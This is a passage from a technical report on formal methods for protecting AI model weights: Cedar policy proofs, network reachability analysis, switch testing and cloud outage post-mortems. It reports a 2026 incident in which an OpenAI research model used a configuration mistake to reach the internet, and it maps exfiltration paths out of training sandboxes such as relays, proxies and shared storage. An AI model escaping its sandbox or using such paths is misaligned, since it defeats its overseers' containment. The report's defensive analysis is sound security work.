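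Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, while testing found 21 across the system. These counts are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the tests covered more code. Eight of the 21 bugs were in the parser and in a tool that formats rules, neither of which has a model. Comparing the Rust code with the model found another ten, a few of which were errors in the model or differences in naming. One of the bugs found by proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which the tests had almost no chance of generating.

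Some disagreements between the model and the Rust code showed that nobody had decided how Cedar should behave. An early version of Cedar could measure the length of text, but the model and the Rust code counted different units, such as bytes and characters, so the team removed the feature. The Rust code also accepted network addresses containing numbers in base 8, while the model rejected them. Programs differ on whether `010` in an address means 8 or 10, so a rule about such an address could cover the wrong machine.

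Inputs chosen independently of each other mostly refer to things that don't exist, as the ShardStore team also found. Cedar's generator therefore creates a schema first, then users and files that fit it, and then rules and requests about them. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just `true` or `false`. A newer generator cut this to 9.7%.

### The gap between the model and the Rust code

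The proofs apply to the Lean model, but applications run the Rust code, and only testing checks that the two agree. Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to close this gap. One was to compile the Lean model and deploy the result, but few programmers know Lean and failures would have been hard to debug. The other was to prove the Rust code correct, but the available tools did not support enough of Rust. AWS closed most of this gap for its own authorization engine by translating proved Dafny code into Java, as Chakarov and colleagues describe.

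The team tests each property for six hours a day, usually with millions of inputs. If ten million random inputs produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in ten million such inputs would produce one. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker's requests, which aren't chosen at random. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that testing missed. In one, the Rust code implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, and the generator never produced an input that exposed the error. The weights rules above use that operator five times.

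The team fixed that bug before Cedar became open source. AWS does not release a new version until the model, proofs and tests are up to date. This rule prevents the drift that affects many TLA+ models. The evidence for Cedar's core is much stronger than for ordinary software, but it doesn't prove that the deployed engine is correct.

### What the analysis tools can answer

A correct engine will still apply a bad rule, so Cedar also translates rules into formulas for an SMT solver, as Zelkova does for AWS's policies. Both translations are *sound*, meaning that if the analysis finds no violation, none exists. Cedar's, unlike Zelkova's, is also *complete*, meaning that every violation it reports could really happen.

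Completeness requires the solver to exclude situations that Cedar doesn't allow. For example, Cedar doesn't allow two teams to contain each other, so a rule that applies only if team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A can never apply. Without this restriction, a solver would find a case where the two teams contain each other and report a false alarm. Adding a formula about every possible team would fix this, but solvers can't always handle such formulas. Cedar's translator instead adds the restriction only for the users, teams and files that the rules can refer to, which is enough because a rule can't search through any others.

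Cutler and colleagues had proved the translation correct only on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a full proof in Lean, which also covers the step that turns the solver's answer into an example request. The model has 2,239 lines and the proofs have 21,747, and the work took 663 hours. Writing the proofs exposed subtle bugs in how the translator simplified formulas and handled errors. Modelling five analyses on top of this and proving them correct took one working day. A developer new to Lean added dates and times, which the expiry condition needs, in eight days.

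The proof assumes that the solver is correct and that the data is well-formed. For example, every user or file that a rule mentions must exist in the data. An application that sends Cedar incomplete data may get a decision the analysis did not predict.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes open-source tools that compare two sets of rules and report whether the sets are equivalent, whether one allows more than the other, or whether each allows something the other refuses. The tools also find rules that have no effect. In AWS's example, a developer splits one long rule for a photo site into three short ones, including a `forbid` rule for private photos. The tool reports that the new rules allow less, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

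A company could write the seven conditions for reading the weights as a reference policy, then use the solver to check whether the live rules ever allow a read that the reference policy denies. With the `forbid` rule in place, they never allow one, even if administrators have permission for everything else. If someone deleted the `forbid` rule, the solver would return an example, such as an administrator reading the weights without approval.

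In 2024, answering such a question took about 75 milliseconds on average. In Torlak's tests, a typical formula took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, but the largest example had only 15 rules. The tests found possible mistakes in three of the eight example applications that Cedar's developers had published.

The proof doesn't cover the Rust engine, so AWS goes too far in claiming that the results exactly match how rules will behave in production. AWS's internal analysis service also runs a Rust version of the translator, which its developers test against the Lean version every day.

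### Companies that don't use Cedar

AWS names MongoDB and StrongDM among Cedar's users, but no AI developer. An AI company's model weights are more likely to be protected by its cloud provider's policies or its own storage system than by Cedar, and a proof about Cedar doesn't cover either.

Engineers can translate existing policies into Cedar to analyse them. Cutler and colleagues did this by hand for a set of sample AWS policies and found it fairly straightforward. But they did not build a general translator, and an error in the translation would make the analysis misleading. For AWS policies, using the tools that analyse them directly is simpler.

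Cedar makes more sense for a new service that releases model weights on request, because the company has to write the access rules anyway. For an older permission system, Cedar's method would be more useful than the language itself. A team could write a small model of the system, prove a few facts about it, and compare it with the running code. The model of how Cedar applies its rules has fewer than 900 lines, though an old system with many special cases would need more.

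### Permissions for AI agents

AWS uses Cedar to limit what AI agents can do. The feature, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). An agent's calls to tools such as databases or payment systems go through a gateway, which checks each call against Cedar rules before passing it on. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the language model should be treated as untrusted, because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance and attackers can plant instructions in the text it reads. The gateway is outside the agent's code, so even a manipulated agent can't make a call the rules don't allow.

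The protection covers only calls that go through the gateway. An agent that can run commands on a machine holding the weights could copy them without calling a tool. Because Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, a limit on each call doesn't limit the total across calls.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool. The stated requirement is that only a user called John can process refunds, of $500 or less. The rule tests `context.input.amount < 500`, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but validation can't catch this kind of error because the rule is valid. Comparing it with a second version that used `<=` would reveal the difference, but someone would have to write that version correctly first.

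AWS also lets customers describe rules in ordinary English and converts them to Cedar. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) adds checks to this kind of conversion. The system breaks the requirements into small statements, has a person or another model approve each one, and then uses Cedar's analysis tools to check the finished rules against the approved statements. Its rules were equivalent to the intended ones on 89% of 200 tasks, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the rules directly.

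The schema can introduce an error that none of these checks will find. In one example, band members may download their band's new album. If the schema records only that a user is "a band member", not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album. The analysis would still find that the rules meet the approved statements, because those statements use the same schema.

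## Proving which machines can reach each other

An access policy controls who can read the weights from storage, but not where a program sends a copy it has already read. The network has to limit that. It carries data in *packets*, small units with a header that gives their source and destination. Whether any packet can get from machine A to machine B depends on routes, which determine where packets go, on firewalls, which drop some packets, and on gateways, which connect one network to another.

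Sending test packets can't settle which machines can reach each other, because there are too many possible packets to try. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes a simplified packet header with five fields: protocol number, source address, destination address, source port and destination port. A port number identifies a service on a machine. The fields take up 104 bits, so there are about 2 × 10³¹ possible headers, and trying them all at a billion packets a second would take about 640 trillion years. An SMT solver can cover them all at once, as it does for requests under an access policy.

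### A broad rule in the wrong place

In a hypothetical cluster, every address begins with 10.0, and the addresses of the training machines begin with 10.0.1. The firewall between the cluster and the internet has three rules for outgoing packets:

```
100   allow   from 10.0.*.*   to port 443
110   deny    from 10.0.1.*   to any port
120   allow   from 10.0.*.*   to port 80
```

The firewall checks each packet against the rules in numerical order and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it drops the packet. An engineer wrote rule 110 to cut the training machines off from the internet. Later a colleague added rule 100 so that other machines could download software over encrypted connections, which use port 443.

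Let *s* be a packet's source address and *p* its destination port. The three rules match under these conditions:

M₁ = (s begins with 10.0) ∧ (p = 443)

M₂ = (s begins with 10.0.1)

M₃ = (s begins with 10.0) ∧ (p = 80)

For the solver, "begins with 10.0.1" is a comparison of the first 24 of the address's 32 bits. A rule takes effect only if it matches and no earlier rule does, so the firewall lets a packet out exactly when

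M₁ ∨ (M₃ ∧ ¬M₁ ∧ ¬M₂)

The bad case is a packet that comes from a training machine and gets out. The engineer therefore adds the condition that *s* begins with 10.0.1, which is the same as M₂. The second half of the formula then contradicts itself, but the first half leaves

(s begins with 10.0.1) ∧ (p = 443)

The solver returns a solution, such as a packet from 10.0.1.5 to port 443. Someone who tested the firewall by loading an unencrypted web page from a training machine, which uses port 80, would have seen the request fail and might have concluded that the isolation worked.

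Moving the deny rule to the top changes the formula to ¬M₂ ∧ (M₁ ∨ M₃). No packet from a training machine can satisfy it, whatever its destination or port. The original mistake would have been harmless in AWS's access policies, where a deny statement overrides an allow regardless of their order.

### Tiros and the AWS network analyzers

A gap in one firewall matters only if some route leads packets to it. Tiros, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues describe, therefore analyses a whole virtual network. It combines a snapshot of a customer's configuration with a formal description of how each AWS component behaves, such as how a route table directs traffic.

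One of its encodings represents the network as a graph of machines, network interfaces, subnets, route tables and gateways. Each link is open or closed depending on the packet's header. For example, the link from a network interface to its subnet is open only to packets with that interface's address as their source. The solver looks for a header and a path whose links are all open to that header. To check that a training subnet is isolated from the internet, an engineer would have the solver look for a path from any training machine to the internet. If the solver finds no such path, none exists in the model.

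The analysis is fast on ordinary networks. On 10,000 randomly chosen customer snapshots from December 2018, the solver MonoSAT took a median of 1.4 seconds and never more than 2.6. A second encoding, in Datalog, took about five seconds but supported more general queries. On artificial networks, MonoSAT could usually handle 100,000 machines, while the Datalog solver could handle 10,000 at most. But on one network of 10,000 machines, MonoSAT took almost an hour and the Datalog solver 81 seconds, because MonoSAT had to list a huge number of separate paths one call at a time. A company that only wants to know whether any path exists can stop after the first.

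AWS uses Tiros to produce evidence for payment-card security audits, and the investment firm Bridgewater has used it to check new network designs before deploying them. Bridgewater wanted to prove that an intruder would have no path for taking data out, and a company guarding its model weights would want the same proof. Backes and colleagues report how fast Tiros runs but not how many mistakes it has found, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how useful it is for catching errors.

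Customers can run similar checks themselves. VPC Reachability Analyzer uses the Tiros model, according to *Debugging network reachability with blocked paths*. The customer names a source and a destination, and the service returns either a path or, as AWS explains, the component that blocks it. This helps an engineer repair a connection. Network Access Analyzer is more useful for checking isolation, because it takes a general requirement, such as that certain subnets have no path to any internet gateway, and lists the paths that violate it.

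AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that the service examines only the configuration and sends no packets. The proof therefore assumes that AWS's equipment carries out the configuration correctly.

### Checking each switch separately at Microsoft

Microsoft has used SecGuru to check firewall rules in its Azure cloud since 2013. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes SecGuru and a newer tool, RCDC, which checks the *forwarding tables* that tell each switch where to send a packet next. Both tools give every device a *local contract*, a requirement that a program can check from that device alone.

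A simple data centre shows how local contracts can establish something about the whole network. Suppose it has three layers of switches. Rack switches connect to the machines, middle switches connect groups of racks, and top switches connect the groups. The contracts are:

- A rack switch delivers packets for its own machines and sends all others up.
- A middle switch sends packets for the racks below it down to the right rack, and sends all others up.
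- A top switch sends each packet down to a middle switch that serves the destination's rack.

If every switch meets its contract, a packet goes up at most twice and then down at most twice, so it arrives and can't loop. The solver can therefore check each switch separately, without examining paths. For 10,000 switches, it has 10,000 small checks that can run in parallel, and after a change to one switch it needs to repeat only that switch's check.

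Local checks also don't need a snapshot of the whole network. Google's *Libra*, an earlier tool for checking forwarding tables, had to handle tables that change constantly in a large data centre. Tables collected a few seconds apart may describe a network that never existed, so a check may report an error that no packet could encounter or miss one that packets did encounter. By 2022, Microsoft was running its checks continuously on more than 100,000 devices.

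The method works only on networks with a regular design, because Padhye and colleagues derive the contracts automatically from the architecture Microsoft planned for Azure's data centres. A network that grew piecemeal, with many exceptions, has no such plan. AI clusters are more like Azure's data centres, since a company usually builds one all at once from identical racks.

The contracts in the example guarantee that packets arrive. Isolation, which requires that certain packets never arrive, can also be proved with local checks. If four gateways are the only way out of a training network, engineers can prove the isolation by checking the rules on those four. They need separate evidence that there is no other way out, because a cable that nobody recorded will be missing from the model too.

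### Testing Google's switches against a model

A switch can have a correct table and still send packets to the wrong place. *SwitchV* (Dak Albab, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google tests for this. Google's engineers use P4, a language for describing how switches process packets, to write a model of what a switch should do. The model has about a thousand lines, while the software on the switch has more than ten million.

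SwitchV turns each table entry into a formula, like the one for the firewall, that is true when a packet matches that entry and no entry with higher priority. The solver Z3 then produces a packet that reaches that entry. SwitchV sends the packet through both the real switch and a simulator running the model, and reports any difference. A second component sends the switch long sequences of valid and invalid requests to change its tables. On one model with 798 table entries, generating the packets took about seven minutes and testing them took one minute.

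The tool found 154 bugs in two switch projects. In one of them, the switch reversed the bytes of a destination address when it wrapped one packet inside another. A reachability proof about that switch's configuration would have been valid even though the packets went to a different address. When the other project changed to a new chip, bugs reappeared in parts that had already passed. The new chip sent the control software packets that were about to expire, even when instructed to do something else with them. Eighteen of the 154 bugs were in the models, not the switches.

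A handful of simple hand-written tests would have found about half of the bugs in the larger project. SwitchV checks that a switch behaves normally on a well-chosen set of packets. It isn't designed to find security bugs, so an attacker could still make a switch that passes misbehave.

Google has kept developing the method. *P4 Based Automated Reasoning for the Networking Masses* (2024) reports that the company had used it for every type of data-centre switch it had deployed since 2020, and that it had found more than 200 bugs and missed fewer than five. The second figure can include only bugs that somebody noticed. A year later, the number of bugs found had passed 300, according to *Automated Switch Validation with Path-Complete Testing at Scale* (Nagy and Kheradmand, 2025).

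They also describe a bug that the tool caught only by luck. One firewall entry worked for packets in the older internet format, IPv4, but failed for the newer one, IPv6. Testing each entry with a single packet would have missed the bug if that packet had been IPv4. In a training cluster, an error like this could make a firewall block one format and let the other through.

The solution is to test every path through the model, meaning every combination of entries that a packet can match. Two tables with 3,000 and 2,000 entries could have six million paths, though many are impossible. For one switch with about 800 entries, the improved search took eight hours and produced two million packets. Testing the switch with them would have taken more than two days. Treating entries that perform the same kind of action as one entry cut the search to seven minutes and the number of packets to 20,000.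 This shortcut assumes that similar entries have the same bugs. That is probably true of most software errors, but the shortcut would miss a fault in a single entry.

### Keeping up with changes

A reachability proof holds for only one configuration. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google makes thousands of configuration changes a day on the network that connects its data centres. A nightly check would leave a mistake in place for hours. It is better to check each change before it takes effect. Microsoft does this and also monitors the live network.

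Even then, two changes that each pass the check can be unsafe together. Suppose a training subnet has neither a route to the internet nor a firewall rule that lets packets out. One engineer adds the route, and the check passes because the firewall still blocks outbound packets. Another engineer adds the firewall rule, and that check passes because it uses the old configuration, which has no route. Once both changes are live, the subnet can reach the internet. To prevent this, the system has to check and apply changes one at a time, or check each one together with all other pending changes.

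Krentsel and colleagues tried Batfish, a widely used tool that predicts a network's behaviour from its configuration files, on 1,500 of Google's production router configurations. Batfish failed on every one because each used a feature it did not support. Missing features were also the most common complaint about such tools in their survey of 30 network engineers.

AWS avoids this difficulty because it built both the virtual network and the model of it. A company with routers from several manufacturers would have to model other firms' software, which changes without notice. Krentsel and colleagues propose running the manufacturers' own router software in an emulator, waiting until the routers agree on their routes, and analysing the resulting forwarding tables exhaustively. This method handled configurations that Batfish could not read. But the emulator doesn't reproduce the physical chips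 that forward packets. It also shows only one outcome, while real routers may settle on different routes if their messages arrive in a different order.

### Several networks in one cluster

A training cluster usually has more than one network, and tools such as Tiros analyse only the kind they were built for. GPUs often exchange data over InfiniBand, a separate type of network with its own addresses. It divides machines into groups called *partitions*, and each connection is either a full or a limited member of a partition. Within one partition, A and B can exchange packets only if

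member(A) ∧ member(B) ∧ (full(A) ∨ full(B))

An engineer could easily add this condition to a reachability graph. Without it, the analysis could treat a sandbox and a storage server as separate because a firewall blocks the ordinary network between them, even though both are full members of the same InfiniBand partition.

Other clusters use Ethernet for this traffic, with *remote direct memory access*, which lets one machine's network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the operating system. A firewall that runs in the operating system can't filter these packets, so the rules have to be in the switches or the network cards. The model has to include them there too, because a proof that relied on the operating system's firewall would show isolation that doesn't exist.

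Management networks need the same attention. Operators use them to restart machines and install software, so they tend to connect to every machine in the cluster, including those that other networks keep apart. A machine on two networks may not forward packets between them, but an intruder who controls it can make it do so. Tiros has a rule for such relays. Machine A can reach machine B through a tunnel if A can log in to B directly, or if A can reach a third machine that can reach B. The analysis can therefore follow chains of any length. It overstates what an ordinary user could do, but when the purpose is to protect weights, overstating access is safer than understating it.

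Shared storage can carry data out of a sandbox without a chain of network connections. If a sandbox can write to a shared directory, and an upload program copies everything in that directory to the cloud, a proof that no packet travels from the sandbox to the internet can be correct even though the sandbox's data still gets there.

Proxies are the most common deliberate exception to isolation. Training machines may need software packages from outside, so a company lets them contact one proxy that fetches packages. The proxy opens its own connection to the internet, with its own source address. A query about single packets therefore finds no path from the training machines to the internet, while a query that includes relays always finds the path the company intended. Neither result helps much, because the risk depends on which requests the proxy forwards, and packet headers don't contain that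 information. Even a proxy limited to approved sites could leak data through the text of the requests. Engineers can at least prove that the proxy is the only way out, and then concentrate testing and monitoring on it.

If any AI company has proved isolation across all the networks of a training cluster, it has not published the result.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had redrawn its network boundaries to stop an intruder who controlled only a single workload from reaching the internet or the company's internal networks. This goal is a fairly precise reachability property.

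About a month later, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration mistake to get some access to the internet, and the company's monitoring caught it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated and closed the gap, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

Whether a proof would have prevented this depends on where the error was. If it was in a route, a firewall rule or a gateway setting, and the engineers' model included that component, a query for any path from the sandbox to the internet would have returned an example before the research model found one. If the error was in the settings of a service that the sandbox was allowed to use, an analysis of packet headers would have correctly shown that only permitted traffic could leave, and so missed the error. It would also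 have missed a flaw in the sandbox software. Since the fault was in a configuration, a check would have been well worth running, but the public description doesn't establish whether it would have worked.

OpenAI has since adopted a simpler rule and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Campbell (2026) reported the change in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, and OpenAI described its wider safeguards on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The models train behind network barriers, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out. If a model does reach the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

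A rule without exceptions is easier to verify. If training may contact nothing outside, every path the solver finds is an error. If it may contact approved sites, engineers have to list the acceptable paths, and the check won't catch a mistake in that list. The attacks by OpenAI's models would cover different failures than a reachability proof. The attacks run against the real switches and software, so they can find faults that no configuration file shows, but they try only some of the possibilities. A proof covers every packet header, but only for the components included in the formal model of the network.

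Staff still have to reach the cluster from internet-connected computers to start jobs and collect results, so an analysis that includes relays will find a path in almost any cluster that people can use remotely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design for facilities that run finished models. It combines strict partitioning and formally verified protocols with *data diodes*, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A diode's direction doesn't depend on a table that someone can edit, so this part of the argument still holds after configuration changes. RAND thinks companies could build such facilities with existing technology, but accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would rule them out for many purposes. Training in them would be difficult because researchers change the software all the time.

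## Outages at providers that use formal methods

AWS, Google and Microsoft all use formal methods to check parts of their systems, and all three had major outages in 2025. Their incident reports are a starting point for judging whether more of this checking would have helped.

### An empty address for DynamoDB

A program that connects to DynamoDB first looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how AWS keeps these records current. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the latest plan to DynamoDB's *endpoints*, the names that customers connect to. All three do the same work so that updates continue if one fails.

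The Enactors use a lock on each endpoint to take turns. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team couldn't depend on its own database to repair that database, so it stored the locks in DNS. Craig Howard, an engineer on the team, described this in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The lock worked correctly on the night of October 19, 2025, but it covered only single updates:

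1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and it was.
2. A then failed to get a lock several times in a row and waited after each attempt. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans.
3. Enactor B applied one of the newer plans to every endpoint and began deleting plans much older than its own.
4. A finally got the lock for the main endpoint and replaced B's plan with its old one. It did not repeat the check from step 1.
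5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because of its age. The main endpoint now had no addresses, so no new connection to DynamoDB in the region could use it.
6. The Enactors tried to install newer plans. Each update also had to record the plan in use as a fallback, but that plan no longer existed, so every update failed.

Without the last step, the next plan would have repaired the record almost immediately. Instead, engineers had to repair the record by hand, and many of their tools relied on the Enactors. One alarm pointed directly at the cause, but it got lost among hundreds of others. The engineers restored the records at 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began.

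### Models written after the outage

DynamoDB's replication protocol has had a TLA+ model for years, but the DNS automation had no model. In a TLA+ discussion group, Markus (2025) quoted a DynamoDB paper reporting that engineers add new features to the replication model and check them before release.

*Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (Younas, 2025) presents a model for the SPIN model checker, based on AWS's public description, with one Planner and two Enactors. SPIN found the error after storing about 23,000 states. In its trace, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3, and the faster one deletes it. Younas fixed the model by making the steps indivisible. In the real system, repeating the age check inside the transaction that changes each endpoint might be enough.

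*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes a TLA+ version that began as ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model. The translation treated all of an Enactor's work as one step, so the error could not occur. The error appeared only after the work was split into taking a plan, applying it and cleaning up. An engineer modelling the system before the outage could easily have used a single step too and missed the error.

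After the outage, AWS's DynamoDB team used Amazon Q, an AI assistant, to help write a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments. The team found that the original design was correct, but the code had drifted from it in small details. Craig Howard concluded that an early model "wouldn't necessarily have helped us in this case". The outsiders found the error because they had modeled the system from a description of the version that failed, not of the original design.

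The team then used Amazon Q to compare the model with the code that was running that day. Some of the differences were harmless simplifications, but others had led to the outage. The team changed the code, repeated the comparison, and had the automation running again in every region by October 28. AWS has not said which details of the model and code no longer matched. If these mismatches also affected ordinary updates, trace validation might have exposed them before the outage.

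### Why other services stayed down

Restoring the DNS records did not end the outage. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and has to check in with the server every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, EC2's management program tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

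AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new work and restarting the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, but a backlog of network settings then left many new virtual machines without working connections. Health checks tested these machines too early, and load balancers repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., so about 12 of its 14.5 hours came after the DNS repair.

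The lease problem looks like a *metastable failure*, in which a system stays down after the trigger is gone because the failure itself creates enough work to keep it down. Ordinary retries can cause this kind of failure. Brooker and Desai count metastable failures among the most important causes of cloud outages.

Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Clients give up after one second and retry at most twice. The server then pauses for five seconds. When it resumes, at least 400 requests are waiting, so a new request has to wait at least four seconds, and its client gives up before then.

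Without retries, the server would clear the backlog in about 20 seconds. But clients do retry, and each new request turns into three attempts. The 80 requests a second that the server handled comfortably before the pause become 240, so the queue keeps growing. The server is working at full speed, but only on requests that clients have abandoned. It can't recover until new requests fall below about 33 a second, the most it can handle at three attempts each.

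An invariant does not detect this overload because no single state breaks a rule. Long queues and retries are both allowed. The server can keep up if 80 requests arrive in the time it takes to answer 100, but not if 240 do. An ordinary TLA+ model does not distinguish these cases because it specifies that requests may arrive and that the server may answer them, but not how often.

A liveness property doesn't help much either. It passes if the model assumes that the server eventually answers in time, but without that assumption TLC reports a violation even for a server with plenty of spare capacity. An engineer who already suspected the problem could add a clock and count the requests at each tick. TLC could then show that the queue never empties, but the result would hold only for the numbers in the model.

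AWS therefore increasingly uses simulation for such failures. A simulator gives each event a time and a rate, so engineers can cause a pause, end it, and see whether the queue drains. They learn only about the loads and delays they try. Brooker and Desai say that the available tools are immature and that modelling a system's stability is expensive. They also note that engineers still widely recommend retrying a fixed number of times after a timeout.

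### A blank field at Google

Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025 began with bad data. Service Control checks permissions and quotas for each request to Google Cloud's APIs. Google had added a new quota check to it two weeks before the outage, according to the company's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google released the code region by region, but no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part never ran during the release.

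On June 12 a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed on a missing value and did so again after each restart. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and turned off the new check everywhere within 40. But in the largest regions, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from, because Service Control lacked the random, increasing delays that would have spread out their requests. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

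A design model could include policies with blank fields, but anyone who thought to add them would probably have handled them in the code too. Property-based testing suits this fault better, because a generator that leaves out fields at random would soon trigger the crash. Cedar's validator catches a similar mistake in access rules.

A model could also have covered how policies spread, with an invariant that no policy reaches every region before one region has used it safely. Google's system violated this invariant by design because it treated quotas as global. Google has since promised to spread such data gradually.

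### A late crash at Microsoft

Azure Front Door delivers websites and other online services from more than 200 locations. It rolls out changes to a customer's settings in stages, and each stage must stay healthy before the next begins. When a rollout is complete, the new settings become the "last known good" copy, which the system restores if it has to undo a later change.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) reports that on October 29, 2025, changes made across two versions of the management software produced incompatible data. The servers loaded this data and passed their health checks, but crashed later during a background task that frees memory used by old settings. By then the data had spread worldwide and replaced the last known good copy.

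Reloading hundreds of thousands of settings took about four and a half hours. The whole outage lasted from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, according to the copy of Microsoft's review in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025).

Checking a small model with TLC could have revealed this flaw in the rollout. The model would need two stages, one bad setting, and a crash that may happen at any time after a server loads the setting. The invariant would be that the last known good copy never crashes a server. TLC would find a run in which the servers load the setting, pass the check, save it as the last known good copy, and then crash.

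Waiting longer between stages would not satisfy the invariant, because the crash could always come later. The designer would have to make the servers finish all the work before the health check. Microsoft has now done this, and Tiwari and colleagues report that such problems appear within ten seconds. But a modeller who treated loading and crashing as one step would have missed the flaw, like the first TLA+ model of the Enactor.

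Front Door had also failed on October 9, when its safeguards worked but engineers bypassed them during a manual clean-up. A model of the pipeline would have passed its checks unless it included that bypass.

### Three outages in 2026

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's largest outages mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Microsoft's large outage on November 12 is still hard to assess, and Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, put off analysing it until the final report.

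Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) gives a much clearer account of a failure on September 29, which disrupted OpenAI's models on Azure in Sweden for almost six hours. A routine deployment cleared a service's caches at a busy time of day. Together with two other defects, this raised traffic to a backend service to about 20 times normal. The service ran out of network connections and could no longer reach its database.

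The service's health check required a database connection, so the system restarted servers that could not reach the database but were otherwise working. This left fewer servers to handle the load, and clients' retries increased it. Adding servers and memory did not help. Service recovered within 18 minutes after engineers removed the database from the health check, even though they had not yet found the source of the traffic. Microsoft does not use the word "metastable" or report when the original surge ended, but the restart loop fits the pattern of a metastable failure. A small model could easily show that losing the database connection makes every server restart, though it couldn't predict the overload.

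The next day, a temporary block on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and a large number of updates resumed at once. Some gateways run in pairs so that one can work while the other restarts. The system marked the first gateway in a pair healthy before it had its routes back, then restarted the second, and some customers lost their connections. Checking a model of two gateways would reveal this error in a few steps.

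On October 20 a power failure in London exposed a mistake that needs only a truth table. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the data centre had two power lines, A and B, and that staff had disconnected B for repairs. When A failed, the backup generators should have started. Let *v* mean that a line has voltage and *c* that it is connected. The controller used the first condition below but needed the second:

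¬v_A ∧ ¬v_B

¬(v_A ∧ c_A) ∧ ¬(v_B ∧ c_B)

Line B still had voltage outside the building, so the generators stayed off until the batteries ran out. These four values have only 16 combinations, and comparing the two formulas would have revealed the error, provided the engineer knew where the sensors were.

### Wrong parts, or too many interactions?

| Outage | Had anyone modelled the failed part? | Could a model express the fault? | Would a small one have found it? | How much was slow recovery? |
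|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB, 2025 | No | Yes | Only if it matched the deployed code | About 12 of 14.5 hours |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | Google does not say | Yes | Only if it allowed blank fields | Up to 2 of 2.7 hours |
| Azure Front Door, 2025 | Microsoft does not say | Yes | Yes, if a crash could follow the health check | About 4.5 of 8.4 hours |
| Azure OpenAI, 2026 | Microsoft does not say | The restart loop, but not the overload | Yes, for the restart loop | Most of it, according to Microsoft |

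The providers may have applied formal methods to the wrong parts. AWS carefully modelled how DynamoDB copies data but not the program that maintains its address. Felipe (2025), in *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, argued that checking a DNS record and then updating it in a separate step had worked for so long that nobody expected trouble. Several of these faults are also simple once isolated.

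That simplicity is partly due to hindsight, since the modellers knew which step to split. A large provider also has a great many programs that look as harmless as those involved in the DynamoDB outage, though Entropic Thoughts quotes a reaction that the race "sounds obvious".

The other interpretation is that interactions nobody modelled will always be the main cause of outages. The long recoveries support this, because they involved a chain of dependencies that no model of a single component would have contained. EC2's leases depended on DynamoDB, and the load balancers' health checks depended on network settings that EC2's recovery had delayed.

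But "always" is too strong. If checking works, the remaining failures will come from whatever engineers did not check, or checked badly. This pattern would appear whether formal methods prevented one outage a year or a hundred.

Prevented outages leave no incident reports, and published reports cover only some of the outages that occur. AWS, for example, commits to publishing summaries only for events with broad and significant effects. A fair test of formal methods would compare failure rates in modelled and unmodelled components of similar difficulty, but none of the three companies has published such a comparison.

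On this evidence, the first reading explains how several of the outages started, and the second better explains why they lasted so long. Providers should model more of their control software, but they also need simulations and large-scale recovery tests. AWS is adding tests of how EC2 recovers its leases.

### Control software in a training cluster

An AI operator's closest equivalents to the programs that failed are those that roll out updates, enforce quotas, restart jobs and delete old files. These programs have permission to change the whole cluster, even though their work can look like minor housekeeping.

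Clean-up code should check whether a file is in use at the moment it deletes the file. Checking only the file's age is not enough, as the deleted DNS plan shows, and could remove a checkpoint that a restarting training job is loading. A new GPU driver might pass a short test during a rollout and then crash hours into training, so operators should keep an older version that the rollout can't overwrite and include late crashes in any formal model of the rollout.

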